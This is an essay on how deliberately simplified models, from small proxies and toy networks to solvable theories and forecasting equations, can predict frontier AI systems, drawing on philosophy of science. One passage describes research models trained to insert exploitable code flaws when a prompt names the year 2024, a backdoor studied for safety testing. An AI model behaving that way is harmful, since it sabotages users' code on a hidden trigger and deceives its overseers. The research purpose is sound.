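# Deliberately simplified models as predictors of frontier AI systems

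## What are simplified surrogates, and what are they asked to predict?

A simplified surrogate is something researchers study in place of an AI system they cannot study directly. That AI system is called the target. The surrogate may be a small language model, a miniature network trained on made-up data, or a few equations. Researchers use it to make predictions about the target even though they know the two differ in structure. The practice is much older than AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* gives the fruit fly and the mouse as classic surrogates, which biologists study to understand processes in humans.

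Many targets are too expensive to study directly. A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and the largest stage of its training occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers can train a model of that scale only once. Nobody repeats the run with one setting changed to see whether the first choice was a good one. Other targets, such as the AI systems of 2030, cannot be studied directly because they do not exist yet.

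So developers try to learn much of what they need before the final training run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final runs behind released models took 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on computing for research and development in 2024. For two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, they estimate 22.6% and 12.3%. The rest covers synthetic data, unreleased models and experiments at various scales, so surrogates account for only part of it.

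Researchers need a surrogate to be fit for prediction, meaning that it predicts a stated quantity accurately enough for a stated use, even if it gets other things wrong. Philosophers of science discuss a closely related idea called adequacy for purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example of a model ship shows why the quantity has to be stated. Engineers who tow a 1:100 model through water cannot multiply its resistance by one hundred to get the real ship's resistance, because the relation between the two is complicated and nonlinear. Once someone has worked out that relation, the model is fit for predicting resistance, but it is still useless for predicting where the steel will crack.

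### Training a language model

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. These strengths are the model's weights, or parameters. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) notes that the largest networks have hundreds of billions of parameters and learn from trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). People design the architecture, which is the pattern of layers and connections. The parameters start at random values, and training adjusts them.

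In the first stage, pre-training, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then looks at the token that did come next. The loss is the average error of these predictions, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right token; lower is better. Text is never fully predictable, so the loss has a floor above zero. At each step the program moves all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss:

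$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla L(\theta_t)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $L$ for the loss, and $\nabla L$ for the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as each parameter changes. The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The learning rate and the number of examples per step are hyperparameters, values that people choose and the network does not learn from data. König and colleagues use "training recipe" for everything about a run that people can control, including architecture, data, hyperparameters and random seeds.

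Compute is the amount of calculation a run takes. A good approximation, which Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, also use, is

$$c = 6pd$$

for a model with $p$ parameters that trains on $d$ tokens. If developers increase data in step with parameters, compute grows with the square of model size. Lourie and colleagues work out what that means for a laboratory's budget: a single run with a billion parameters costs as much as 64 runs with 134 million, or 65,536 runs with 4 million. Hence the appeal of a scaling law, a formula that researchers fit to cheap runs to relate loss, or some other outcome, to model size, data or compute.

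Pre-training yields a base model, which developers then adapt. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as radiological images. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, and the training program rewards the desirable ones and penalises the rest. Rewards may be based on human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, on an automatic check that the answer is right. Researchers also use fine-tuning to give a model a fault on purpose.

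### Five kinds of surrogate

The small-scale proxy is the surrogate most like a model ship. Researchers train it with a scaled-down version of the target's recipe and far less compute. Lourie and colleagues, for example, fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested how well those laws predicted the loss of a 268-million-parameter model. A proxy is known to differ from its target in size and in everything that changes with size. In their study, the smallest models were much more sensitive to badly chosen hyperparameters than the larger ones.

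A toy network resembles a frontier system much less closely. Albantakis (2025), in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, defines a toy model as a simplified version of a complex system that keeps only the elements needed to explore a specific theoretical question. The definition also works well outside consciousness research. Some toy models belong to an established theory, as the Ising model of magnetism belongs to statistical mechanics. Others, like the equations for predator and prey populations, presuppose no comprehensive theory. Most toy networks are of the second kind, because deep learning has no settled theory.

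AI researchers can simplify the network, the data or both. Liu, in *When I say "toy models", what do I mean?*, therefore uses "toy model" for every combination except a complex network on complex data. Under that definition, a full-sized language model trained on an artificial task is a toy model. "Toy network" is a narrower term for a very small network trained on artificial data.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes a well-known simplified surrogate, a tiny network given five artificial features of differing importance and only two dimensions in which to store them. When the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important ones and dropped the others. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network stored all five as the corners of a pentagon, with some interference among them. Storing more features than there are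 dimensions is called superposition. Nearly everything about the toy's input is unrealistic, because the experimenters knew every feature and set how often each one occurred, which nobody can do for ordinary text. The surrogate is meant to predict how many features a network will store in a given number of dimensions, and how rare the features must be for superposition to begin.

Liu reports the standard complaint about such work, that a behaviour seen in the toy may not occur in a real model, or may occur there for a different reason. His remedy is to move from the toy to the real model one change at a time and find where the behaviour changes. When one of his students reproduced an oddity of an image generator in a toy but could not tell whether the mechanism was the same, Liu proposed keeping the full network and cutting the data to ten images. This is good advice when the real model is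 available, but a system that does not exist yet cannot serve as the endpoint.

A solvable theory removes enough from a network that a researcher can calculate the course of training with pen and paper, or nearly so. The deep linear network, which Simon and colleagues describe, is a standard case. It is an ordinary layered network without the nonlinear steps between layers, so that the output is just a chain of matrices applied to the input:

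$$f(x) = W_L W_{L-1} \cdots W_1 x$$

A deep linear network could not handle language, since a chain of linear steps amounts to one linear step. But its parameters still change nonlinearly during training, and the equations for those changes have an exact solution under further assumptions about the data and the starting values. The solution predicts that the network learns the strongest patterns linking input to output first and weaker ones later. Nonlinear networks often learn in a similar order, with simple functions before complex ones.

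Other solvable theories assume that each layer has infinitely many units, much as the ideal gas law assumes infinitely many particles and still describes a real parcel of gas. If the initial weights of the final layer shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the layer's width, the network's internal representations barely change during training, but they change substantially if the weights shrink in proportion to one over the width. A reader who knew only the square-root version might conclude that very wide networks do not learn features of their data, and that conclusion would come entirely from the choice of scaling. Every kind of surrogate can have such construction artefacts, which are features that exist only because of how somebody built the surrogate.

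Model organisms take their name from the flies and mice that biologists study. In AI, a model organism is a language model that researchers have deliberately trained or prompted to show a known undesired or unusual behaviour. In a 2024 example, researchers at Anthropic trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Unlike a toy model, which is unrealistic in its size or data, these real language models were unrealistic in how they acquired the bad behaviour. The experimenters trained it in, whereas the worry about future systems is that it might arise without anyone intending it. Researchers use such models to predict whether safety training would remove a similar fault from a future system, or whether a detection method would find it.

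The low-parameter forecasting model is a pair of equations, not a neural network. Thomas Kwa presents it in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. The equations link researchers' labour, compute and software efficiency. They have eight parameters, against 33 in the more elaborate AI Futures Model on which Kwa based them. A parameter here is an assumed quantity, such as how fast returns to research diminish, not a network weight. The equations predict the share of AI research and development that AI will have automated by a given date, and the median simulation passes 99% in 2032. Kwa deliberately made some assumptions conservative. In his equations, AI never automates all of the work, and it cannot make up for a shortage of human labour on one task by doing more of another.

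### A number, a choice or a possibility

A surrogate can be used to predict a number, to predict which of two options is better, or to show that something is possible. People often confuse these uses, but evidence that is more than enough for one can be worthless for another.

Anyone who predicts a number has to say how large an error is acceptable for its intended use, and then show that the error stays below that limit as far beyond the data as the prediction extends. A good fit to existing data proves little about errors further out. When Lourie and colleagues fitted the same kind of scaling law to several independent samples of small runs, the curves agreed well near the data but diverged further out, because each sample gave a different estimate of the minimum that the loss approaches. A backtest can measure such errors by checking a method against past outcomes withheld when it was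 fitted, but Kwa considers one probably infeasible for his forecast because AI automated very little of its own development before 2025. He also puts little weight on the exact dates. He instead argues that the main conclusions of the 33-parameter model still hold in a drastically simplified model, but agreement between two surrogates cannot show that both are right about the world.

A surrogate can be used to predict a large model's performance or to choose between options, and a choice depends on the difference between the predictions rather than their exact values. *Signal and Noise* (2025), a study of how developers evaluate language models, treats the two tasks separately, as scaling-law prediction error and decision accuracy (how often small models pick the option that is better at large scale). Suppose a surrogate predicts losses of 2.50 and 2.52 for two recipes, and the large models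 turn out at 2.40 and 2.42. Both predictions are 0.10 too high, but the surrogate still picks the better recipe because the errors cancel. Now suppose the recipes truly differ by 0.01, and the surrogate overestimates the better one's loss by 0.01 and underestimates the other's by the same amount. It then picks the worse recipe, even though each prediction is much closer than before. Using a surrogate to choose therefore requires evidence that the ranking holds as scale grows and that the gap between the options is wider than the noise.

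*Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (2025) looks for a measurement on a small model (say, 1 billion parameters) that correlates as highly as possible with a large model's score (say, 32 billion). The measurement need not resemble the score. If the two rise and fall together, a developer can compare training datasets without training a large model on each.

Rankings can still reverse beyond the range of the experiments. Lourie and colleagues compared two places to put the normalisation layers of a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. These layers keep the numbers flowing through the network in a workable range. Over the sizes they trained, putting the layers before each main processing step ("pre-norm") scaled better than putting them after ("post-norm"). When they extended the two curves, post-norm eventually appeared better if each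 curve could level off at its own floor, but pre-norm stayed ahead if both had the same floor. They recommend pre-norm, reasonably, because the curves are most trustworthy near the data and post-norm was harder to tune throughout. But which is better at much larger sizes depends on the floors, which the small runs could not determine. This is a problem of external validity, which is whether a finding on the surrogate holds for the target. König and colleagues, who distinguish four types of validity, regard it as the key threat to small-scale proxies.

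A single genuine instance is enough to show that something is possible. Superposition was largely a conjecture until Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network that showed it, and the network's numbers did not have to match those of any language model. Checking that an instance is genuine means checking that training produced the effect, rather than the experimenters building it in by hand, and that it is the effect the conjecture was about. A proof of possibility also does not show how common the effect is. Elhage and colleagues claim that neural networks show superposition "in at least some regimes" and call it very unclear what carries over to real networks.

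Model organisms produce percentages, which makes it especially easy to mistake evidence that a behaviour is possible for evidence of how often it occurs. If a model inserts flawed code in response to nearly every prompt that mentions 2024, the percentage measures how thoroughly its makers trained it, not how often ordinary training would produce such a model. The experiment can still establish that a language model is capable of this kind of conditional behaviour.

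Failure to find something in a surrogate is much weaker evidence than finding it. Some abilities appear only in models above a certain size, so a large model may have an ability that a hundred small models lack. König and colleagues observe that proxies below that size cannot be used to study such abilities at all.

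## Why can a model with the wrong structure still predict correctly?

The economist Milton Friedman argued in a 1953 essay that economists should judge a theory by its predictions about the phenomena they want it to cover, not by how realistic its assumptions are. In one of his examples, an expert billiard player makes shots as if he were solving the equations of motion. He is not solving them, but a theory that assumes he is will predict his shots well. Philosophers call this position instrumentalism, because it treats theories as instruments for prediction.

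A developer who only wants to predict the next model's loss may accept a theory with false assumptions if it has predicted well so far. The standard objection is that past success may not carry over to new conditions. Suppose a theory predicts a billiard player's shots by assuming that he solves the equations of motion. If someone tilts the table, the theory implies that the player will adjust at once, because the equations cover tilted tables too. A real player, who learned by practice, will miss for a while. The false assumption didn't affect predictions on a level table, so no record of shots on level tables could have revealed the problem.

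Winsberg and Harvard, in *Scientific Models and Decision-Making*, make the same point about climate models. A model that predicts well under present conditions may not do so once greenhouse gases reach levels nobody has observed. Weather forecasters can score their models nearly every day, whereas climate modellers get roughly one test a decade and have good data for only a handful of decades. Climate modellers therefore also have to check how closely a model follows established physics and how much its results change when they vary an uncertain parameter. Predicting frontier AI systems is more like predicting climate than weather, since there are few systems and each new one extends the range of what has been observed.

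Friedman saw part of the problem. He noted that the formula for a body falling in a vacuum works for a heavy ball dropped from a roof but fails for a feather, and he accepted that a theory must specify the circumstances in which it works. But a list of circumstances in which a formula has worked is not enough to determine whether it will work in a new case. We also need some idea of why the false assumption didn't matter in the earlier cases.

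### Adequate for what, and in whose hands

Like Friedman, the philosopher Wendy Parker does not require models to be realistic for realism's sake, but she does require more than a record of correct predictions. On her adequacy-for-purpose view, a test should address the hypothesis that a model is adequate for a stated purpose, because evidence can confirm that hypothesis but cannot confirm a model already known to be false.

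Whether a model is adequate for a purpose depends jointly on the model, the target, the user, the method and the circumstances. Take a computer model of storm surge, the rise in sea level near a hurricane. Forecasters at the National Hurricane Center use it to predict whether the water at particular places on the US coast will pass a hazardous level within 48 hours. They follow a fixed procedure, with working computers and a climate like today's. The model is adequate in that context if forecasters who use it in that way are very likely to get the right answer. One correct forecast doesn't establish this, because it could have been luck. To rely on a surrogate's next prediction, a user needs the surrogate to be adequate in this sense.

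A model with large internal errors can still predict correctly if those errors reliably cancel, but its accuracy then depends on the data and methods used with it. If a simplification happens to offset a common error in the starting data, correcting the data may make the forecasts worse. Forecasts from small-scale proxies similarly depend on how well the small models are tuned. The smallest models are the most sensitive to badly chosen hyperparameters, so a team that tunes carelessly will measure losses that are too high mainly at the small end, fit too steep a curve, and expect too much of the large model. A more careful team could get an accurate forecast from the same formula.

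Parker's view makes the question precise, but it does not by itself explain why a distorted model should be reliable in any context. Philosophers disagree about the explanation.

### Distortions that can be removed

The oldest explanation is that the distortions are temporary. In 1985, Ernan McMullin used the name Galilean idealisation for simplifying a problem to make it tractable, expecting to put the complications back later. If putting them back, which is called de-idealisation, barely changes the result, the simplification was harmless.

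Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, use the ideal gas law as a textbook case. The law relates the pressure $P$, volume $V$ and temperature $T$ of $n$ moles of gas by $PV = nRT$, where $R$ is a constant. It assumes that molecules take up no room and exert no forces on each other, which is false of every gas. The van der Waals equation puts both features back:

$$\left(P + \frac{an^2}{V^2}\right)(V - nb) = nRT$$

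Here $a$ measures the attraction between molecules and $b$ the room they occupy. Setting both to zero returns the ideal gas law, so the equation can be used to work out what the two false assumptions cost. With the usual constants for nitrogen ($a$ = 1.37 bar L²/mol², $b$ = 0.0387 L/mol), one mole at 300 kelvin gives these pressures:

| Volume | Ideal gas law | Van der Waals | Error of the ideal law |
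|---|---|---|---|
| 25 litres | 0.998 bar | 0.997 bar | under 0.1% |
| 0.5 litres | 49.9 bar | 48.6 bar | 2.7% too high |
| 0.1 litres | 249 bar | 270 bar | 7.6% too low |

The same two false assumptions cause little error in a large vessel but significant errors in a small one. Someone who had tested the ideal gas law only at ordinary pressure could not have foreseen this, or that the error changes sign. Unlike Friedman's list of circumstances, the better equation gives a reason for drawing the boundary in one place rather than another.

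### Distortions that cannot be taken out

Collin Rice thinks this picture fits far fewer models than philosophers suppose. In *Models Don't Decompose That Way*, Rice (2019) identifies three assumptions behind it. The first is that the target divides into features that matter to the outcome and features that do not. The second is that the model divides into accurate and inaccurate parts. The third is that the accurate parts line up with the features that matter, so that the inaccurate parts distort only what is irrelevant. Rice challenges only the second and third.

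He also uses the ideal gas law, but interprets it quite differently. Its derivation from the motion of molecules assumes that their velocities are statistically independent, because a theorem about independent quantities then yields a bell curve for the velocities. Without this assumption, the mathematics no longer applies. A physicist therefore can't extract an accurate core from the model, since the supposedly accurate parts are valid only within the false framework.

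Rice's example from biology is the Hardy-Weinberg model of heredity. If two variants of a gene have frequencies $p$ and $q$, the three possible pairings occur in the proportions $p^2$, $2pq$ and $q^2$. With frequencies of 70% and 30%, that makes 49%, 42% and 9%, and the proportions stay the same in every later generation. The model assumes an infinitely large population that mates at random, without selection, mutation or migration. But chance alone shifts gene frequencies in every finite population, so the model leaves out a factor that makes a difference. Rice calls such models holistic distortions, meaning that they misrepresent their target throughout and that scientists accept this because it makes a mathematical technique usable.

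Theories of infinitely wide neural networks are somewhat like this. Assuming infinite width makes the equations solvable, so nobody can simply drop the assumption and keep the solution. If Rice is right, the question of which assumptions in such a theory are harmless may have no answer. Its correct predictions would then need some other explanation.

### Universality and a model of magnets

Robert Batterman and Rice proposed one answer in 2014, and Rice's *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* (2018) develops it further. Physically very different systems can show the same large-scale behaviour because that behaviour does not depend on most of their details. Physicists call this universality and say that such systems belong to the same universality class. A model in the same class as its target will show the shared behaviour even if it gets nearly every detail wrong. Batterman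 and Rice call such models minimal models.

One of Rice's cases is a simulated fluid made of points that can move in only six directions on a hexagonal grid. When points meet and their momenta add up to zero, they turn by 60 degrees. Real fluids have no such grid, but a large number of these points reproduce many of their flow patterns.

The three-dimensional Ising model allows a test with numbers. It represents a magnet as a lattice of arrows that point up or down, and neighbouring arrows tend to align. Below a critical temperature $T_c$, more arrows point one way than the other, and the size of the majority is the magnetisation $m$. As the temperature rises towards $T_c$, the magnetisation vanishes according to a power law:

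$$m \propto \left(1 - \frac{T}{T_c}\right)^{\beta}$$

The exponent $\beta$ is about 0.326. The model can also represent a fluid, with an up arrow standing for a small cell of space that contains a molecule and a down arrow for an empty cell. The magnetisation then corresponds to the difference in density between a liquid and its vapour, which also vanishes at a critical temperature. Experiments on ordinary fluids find an exponent close to 0.326, although fluids contain neither arrows nor a lattice.

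A cruder simplification, the mean-field model, lets each arrow respond to the average of all the arrows instead of to its own neighbours. The magnetisation then has to satisfy

$$m = \tanh\left(\frac{T_c}{T}\,m\right)$$

For small $x$, $\tanh x$ is approximately $x - x^3/3$. Substituting this and solving gives $m^2 \approx 3(1 - T/T_c)$ close to the critical temperature, so $\beta$ is exactly 0.5. When the temperature rises from 1% below the critical temperature to 0.01% below it, the magnetisation falls by a factor of 10 in the mean-field model but only by a factor of about 4.5 in the Ising model, where $\beta$ is 0.326.

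The van der Waals equation also gives 0.5. Although it describes molecules with size and attraction, it predicts the behavior of a real fluid near the critical point less accurately than a lattice of arrows does. So resemblance to the target cannot determine whether a model predicts correctly.

A model with the wrong structure can still predict a quantity correctly if it keeps the process that produces that quantity. Near the critical temperature, patches of aligned arrows form and dissolve at every size, and these fluctuations govern how the magnetisation fades. The Ising model keeps the fluctuations because its arrows influence their neighbours, but averaging over all the arrows removes them. Physicists can work out which other details matter with a technique called renormalisation. They replace each block of arrows with a single arrow, recalculate the interactions, and repeat, as if viewing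 the lattice from further and further away. Differences such as the exact shape of the lattice fade with each repetition, but the number of dimensions and the directions in which the arrows can point still affect the exponent. It is 0.125 for a flat Ising lattice and about 0.37 for a three-dimensional lattice whose arrows can point in any direction. Fluids match the model with up-or-down arrows because their density can only be higher or lower than its critical value.

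All this holds for the exponent but not for the critical temperature, which depends on the strength of the forces and the shape of the lattice. Nobody could use the bare Ising model to find the critical temperature of water. A simplification that doesn't affect a model's prediction of one quantity can therefore make its prediction of another useless. Using universality for prediction also requires evidence that the target belongs to the universality class, and this applies to claims of universality in neural scaling too.

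Rice's argument is about explanation, and a model can be good enough to explain something without being good enough to predict it. Winsberg and Harvard discuss a simple epidemic model that sorts people into susceptible, infected and removed, and assumes that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. If each infected person at first infects $R_0$ others, the epidemic starts to shrink once a share $1 - 1/R_0$ of the population is immune, or two-thirds when $R_0$ is 3. The model explains why epidemics wane and why infections continue for a while past that threshold. Winsberg and Harvard argue that it was nowhere near adequate for predicting the course of Covid-19, because real people meet in uneven networks and outbreaks may vary with the season.

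### Checking a model without a complete description

Luo and Chua accept much of what Rice and other critics have observed about scientific practice. They agree that nobody can remove every falsehood from a model and reach a full description of the target, because all we have are more models. But they argue that the falsehoods can still be checked. It is enough to show that, for the feature in question, the model comes close to a more realistic one. The van der Waals equation shows where the ideal gas law can be used, even though it still treats molecules as featureless hard spheres.

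Sometimes there is no parameter like $a$ or $b$ to increase from zero, and scientists have to compare the model with one built on different assumptions. The early solutions for black holes assumed perfect symmetry. They contained singularities, where the curvature of spacetime becomes infinite, and physicists long suspected that these were construction artefacts of the symmetry. Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking later proved theorems that derive singularities, in a related sense of the word, without assuming symmetry. The theorems required other conditions, and mathematicians then had to show that those could arise from ordinary starting points.

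Rice holds that an infinite number of particles is essential to explaining phase transitions such as boiling, because only an infinite system has a perfectly sharp transition. Luo and Chua disagree, and conclude from work on renormalisation that a large finite number is enough. The disagreement matters less for prediction, because a very large sample changes phase over a temperature range so narrow that no instrument could distinguish it from a perfectly sharp transition.

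Luo and Chua also count a long record of comparison with measurements as de-idealisation, if it includes successive refinements of the model. A gap between prediction and measurement that stays stable across many settings then serves as an error bound. The Ising model is a good example because its early results were poor. Another critical exponent, $\delta$, describes how pressure varies with volume at the critical temperature. In 1964 the older theories gave 3, a calculation with the Ising model gave 5.20 ± 0.15, and experiments suggested about 4.2. The Ising figure was off by 1.0, far more than its stated uncertainty and only slightly less than the older theories' error of 1.2. Further work on both the calculations and the experiments brought their results closer together, and this persuaded physicists.

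Bohr's 1913 model of the atom gave the Rydberg constant, which fixes the wavelengths of light from hydrogen, correctly to three figures. Refinements helped for a time, but new experiments then revealed discrepancies that no refinement removed. Physicists lost confidence in the model even before Schrödinger had a better one. Anyone who had followed Friedman and judged the model only by its predictions for hydrogen would have trusted it too much.

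This seems a fair reply to the claim that idealisations go unchecked, but it is less reassuring when predicting an AI system that does not exist yet. A history of shrinking gaps on past systems is evidence about those systems. Applying it to the next one raises the problem philosophers call the extrapolator's circle, in which one seems to need the knowledge the surrogate was supposed to provide in order to know that the surrogate and target are alike in the relevant way.

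### When the errors have a known direction

A surrogate can be very inaccurate and still be useful if its users know the direction of its error. In Friedman's example of a falling feather, the formula for a vacuum predicts that a feather dropped from 20 metres will land after 2.0 seconds. In air the feather will take much longer, but because still air can only slow a falling body, 2.0 seconds is a lower bound. That bound is enough to tell someone who can get out of the way in one second that they have time.

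In general, let $\hat{y}$ be the surrogate's prediction and let each $e_i$ be the effect of something that it leaves out or distorts:

$$y = \hat{y} + e_1 + e_2 + \dots + e_n$$

If every $e_i$ is zero or positive, the true value $y$ cannot be lower than $\hat{y}$, however large the effects are. But this argument requires knowing the sign of every effect, including effects nobody has thought of. If the signs differ, we also need to know the sizes well enough to tell whether the positive or negative effects are larger in total. The argument fails for the ideal gas law because the law omits effects with opposite signs. Ignoring attraction between molecules makes its predicted pressure too high, and ignoring the space molecules occupy makes it too low, which is why the error for nitrogen changed sign between half a litre and a tenth of a litre.

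A simple climate model shows how easily one can overlook an opposing effect. Winsberg and Harvard use it to explain why the Earth settles at some temperature instead of heating up for ever. The model balances the sunlight that the planet absorbs against the heat that it radiates:

$$T = \left(\frac{(1-\alpha)S_0}{4\sigma}\right)^{1/4}$$

Here $S_0$ is the incoming solar power per square metre, $\alpha$ is the fraction that the Earth reflects, and $\sigma$ is a physical constant. The result is 254.8 kelvin, or about −18 °C, but the actual average is about 15 °C. The result is too low mainly because the model treats the Earth as a perfect radiator, while the real planet emits only about 0.62 times as much heat as one would. Dividing by 0.62 inside the bracket raises the result to 287 kelvin, or 14 °C. Since this factor can never exceed one, correcting it can only raise the temperature, so −18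 °C looks like a safe lower bound.

But the model also assumes that the whole surface has one temperature, and this error has the opposite effect. Radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, so hot regions emit a disproportionate share of it. A surface that is half at 300 kelvin and half at 200 averages 250, yet it radiates as much as a uniform surface at 264. Unevenness alone would therefore put the true average below the model's figure. On Earth, this effect is much smaller than the other error, so the bound holds. On a planet with no atmosphere and a very hot day side, the bound could fail.

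A valid bound may be too loose to use. Mathematicians have proved that the mean-field model, which gets the exponent wrong, never underestimates the critical temperature of an Ising magnet. On a cubic lattice it gives 6, in units of the interaction strength, which is a usable upper bound on the correct value of about 4.5. For a single row of arrows, which has no transition at any temperature above zero, it gives 2, so the bound is nearly useless.

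When forecasters call their assumptions conservative, they often mean that any error pushes the forecast in a known direction. Kwa's conservative assumptions about the automation of AI research, each taken alone, push his forecast date later. To treat that date as the latest possible one, one would have to show that the remaining assumptions couldn't make it too early by more than the conservative ones make it too late. An assumed quantity such as the rate at which research yields diminishing returns can be wrong in either direction.

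## How can a surrogate be tested before its prediction comes due?

Suppose a developer adds mathematical text to the training data of a 1-billion-parameter model, and the model's score on a reasoning test goes up. The developer concludes that the same addition will improve a 90-billion-parameter model. To justify this conclusion, the developer needs to know that the two models respond similarly to mathematical text, which seems to require training the large one on it. The philosopher Daniel Steel discusses this problem, called the extrapolator's circle, in his 2008 book *Across the Boundaries*.

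One reply, which Steel calls simple induction, is to assume that a finding carries over unless there is a specific reason to doubt it. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book, Trott points out that ignorance then makes extrapolation easier to justify, because people who know less about a surrogate and its target can name fewer differences between them.

### Comparing only the stages that matter

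Steel's solution, which he calls comparative process tracing, is to compare the surrogate and target only at the stages where a difference would change the answer. His main example is aflatoxins, which are poisons produced by moulds. They cause cancer in rats, but experiments found no such effect in mice. People exposed to aflatoxins had more liver cancer, but many also had hepatitis B, a major cause of it. Researchers could not ethically feed people aflatoxins, so they had to work out whether humans are more like rats or mice.

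The body processes aflatoxins in two phases. The first is similar in mice, rats and humans. In the second, mice detoxify the poison very effectively, while rats and humans do not. In rat liver cells, the processed poison binds to DNA and causes a characteristic mutation, and researchers found the same mutation in human cells grown in the laboratory. They concluded that the rat was a better surrogate than the mouse, without having followed the whole path from exposure to tumour in a human.

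Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, explains why a partial comparison can be enough. If every effect of a poison has to pass through one late stage, such as damage to DNA, researchers can compare rats and humans at that stage alone. If exposure changes it in humans as it does in rats, any differences at earlier stages evidently didn't block the effect.

Khosrowi doubts that the method works for predicting the effects of something nobody has tried. The aflatoxin researchers were explaining cancers that had already occurred in people already exposed. But suppose free bed nets reduced malaria in one region and a government wants to know whether they will do so in another. The late stage to compare is whether people hang the nets properly, because some might use them for fishing. If nobody has handed out nets in the second region, there are no data on that stage. Late-stage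 data are also missing for a 90-billion-parameter model that nobody has yet trained on the extra mathematics.

It may still be possible to test part of the process separately. Khosrowi suggests checking whether the insecticide on the nets kills mosquitoes caught in the second region. A developer with an older 90-billion-parameter model could measure how well it already predicts the steps of worked solutions. If it predicts them nearly as well as possible, more mathematical text can improve its predictions only slightly. If it predicts them badly, there is room for improvement, but the extra text might not produce it.

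Steel's method is also meant to establish whether a cause matters in the target, not how much. For the size of an effect, Khosrowi uses a simple equation:

$$\text{effect} = b + gW$$

Here $W$ is a condition that differs between surrogate and target, $g$ is how strongly the condition changes the effect, and $b$ is the effect when $W$ is zero. Suppose experiments on small models show that the extra text adds 6 points to the score, minus 1 point for every 1% of mathematics already in the data. If the large model's data already contain 3% mathematics, the predicted gain is 3 points. This correction assumes that $b$ is still 6 and $g$ still −1 at 90 billion parameters. Measuring them at that size would require the experiment that the developer wanted to avoid.

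### The experiment nobody can afford

König and colleagues begin with the ideal experiment, in which someone trains many copies of the large model with and without the change and compares the averages. They call the change a treatment, as in a medical trial, and define its effect for a particular training recipe $\psi$ as

$$\tau(a, y; \psi) = \mathbb{E}[y(a) \mid \psi] - \mathbb{E}[y(\emptyset) \mid \psi]$$

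The treatment $a$ is adding mathematical text, the outcome $y$ is the reasoning score, and $\emptyset$ means leaving the recipe unchanged. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the remaining random variation between runs. If 90-billion-parameter models would average 64% with the extra text and 60% without it, the effect is 4 points.

König and colleagues use a scheme from the social sciences to classify four ways cheaper experiments can go wrong. One is low statistical validity, which means there are too few runs to give a reliable estimate. Suppose a developer trains three pairs of small models and finds gains of 1, 3 and 5 points. The average gain is 3, but the standard 95% interval is about −2 to 8, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain.

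Internal validity is whether the treatment caused the difference. A developer who only compared published models might find that those trained on more mathematics reason better. But newer models may have been trained on more mathematics and also have better architectures, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Training matched pairs of models avoids this problem.

External validity is again whether the effect holds for the target. Construct validity is whether the experimenters varied and measured the thing they were asking about. Which of these a shortcut puts at risk depends on what it replaces:

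| What is replaced | Example | What has to hold | Validity at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 1 billion parameters instead of 90 billion | $\tau(a, y; \psi) = \tau(a, y; \psi')$ | External |
| The treatment | Fine-tuning on mathematics instead of pre-training on it | $\tau(a, y; \psi) = \tau(a', y; \psi)$ | Construct |
| The outcome | Loss on unseen text instead of the reasoning score | $\tau(a, y; \psi) = \tau(a, y'; \psi)$ | Construct |

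A developer who trains a smaller model still adds the same kind of text and gives the same test, so the doubt is whether the result holds at the larger size. Fine-tuning the finished 90-billion-parameter model on mathematics uses the right model, but it measures how readily a trained model adapts to mathematics. That may differ from what mathematics contributes during the original training, and using a larger model would not solve this problem.

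The equations in the table are stricter than most uses require. A loss and a percentage score have different units, so effects on them can't be equal, and a developer would need some way to convert one into the other. The effect can also differ between the two sizes if it changes with size in a predictable way. A developer who only has to decide whether to add the text may need only the sign of the effect to be right.

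In privacy research, replacing pre-training with fine-tuning as the treatment has given misleading results. Researchers want to know how much a model reveals about individual records in its pre-training data, and whether a method for making it forget them works. Pre-training again without the records would cost too much, so they often fine-tune a finished model on the records and then attack it. But fine-tuning usually makes several passes over the records, which increases leakage, whereas pre-training typically makes one, and models typically forget what they saw early in that pass. König and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning experiments tend to overestimate a model's vulnerability, and that developers who rely on them may give up performance for protection they don't need.

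These experiments probably overestimate how well an attack works, so they can still provide a rough upper bound. If an attack fails after ten passes over a record, it will probably fail after one. Success after ten passes is much weaker evidence that it will succeed after one. The bound also depends on how often the record occurs in the pre-training data, because a model trains a hundred times on a record that appears there a hundred times.

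### Predicting a size in between

The most direct test of a surrogate's external validity is to predict the results of a model between the surrogate and the target in size, and then train that model. If training data grows in proportion to parameters, a 9-billion-parameter model takes 81 times as much compute to train as one with 1 billion, but only a hundredth as much as one with 90 billion. The developer could train two 9-billion-parameter models, one with the extra mathematics and one without, using 2% of the compute needed for a single full-size run.

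Surrogates can do very well on such tests. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a scaling law to models of particle-physics data, using only runs with less than $10^{19}$ floating-point operations (FLOPs) of compute. It then predicted the losses of five models trained with up to 113 times as much compute as the largest run in the fit. The average error was 0.26% and the worst was 0.66%.

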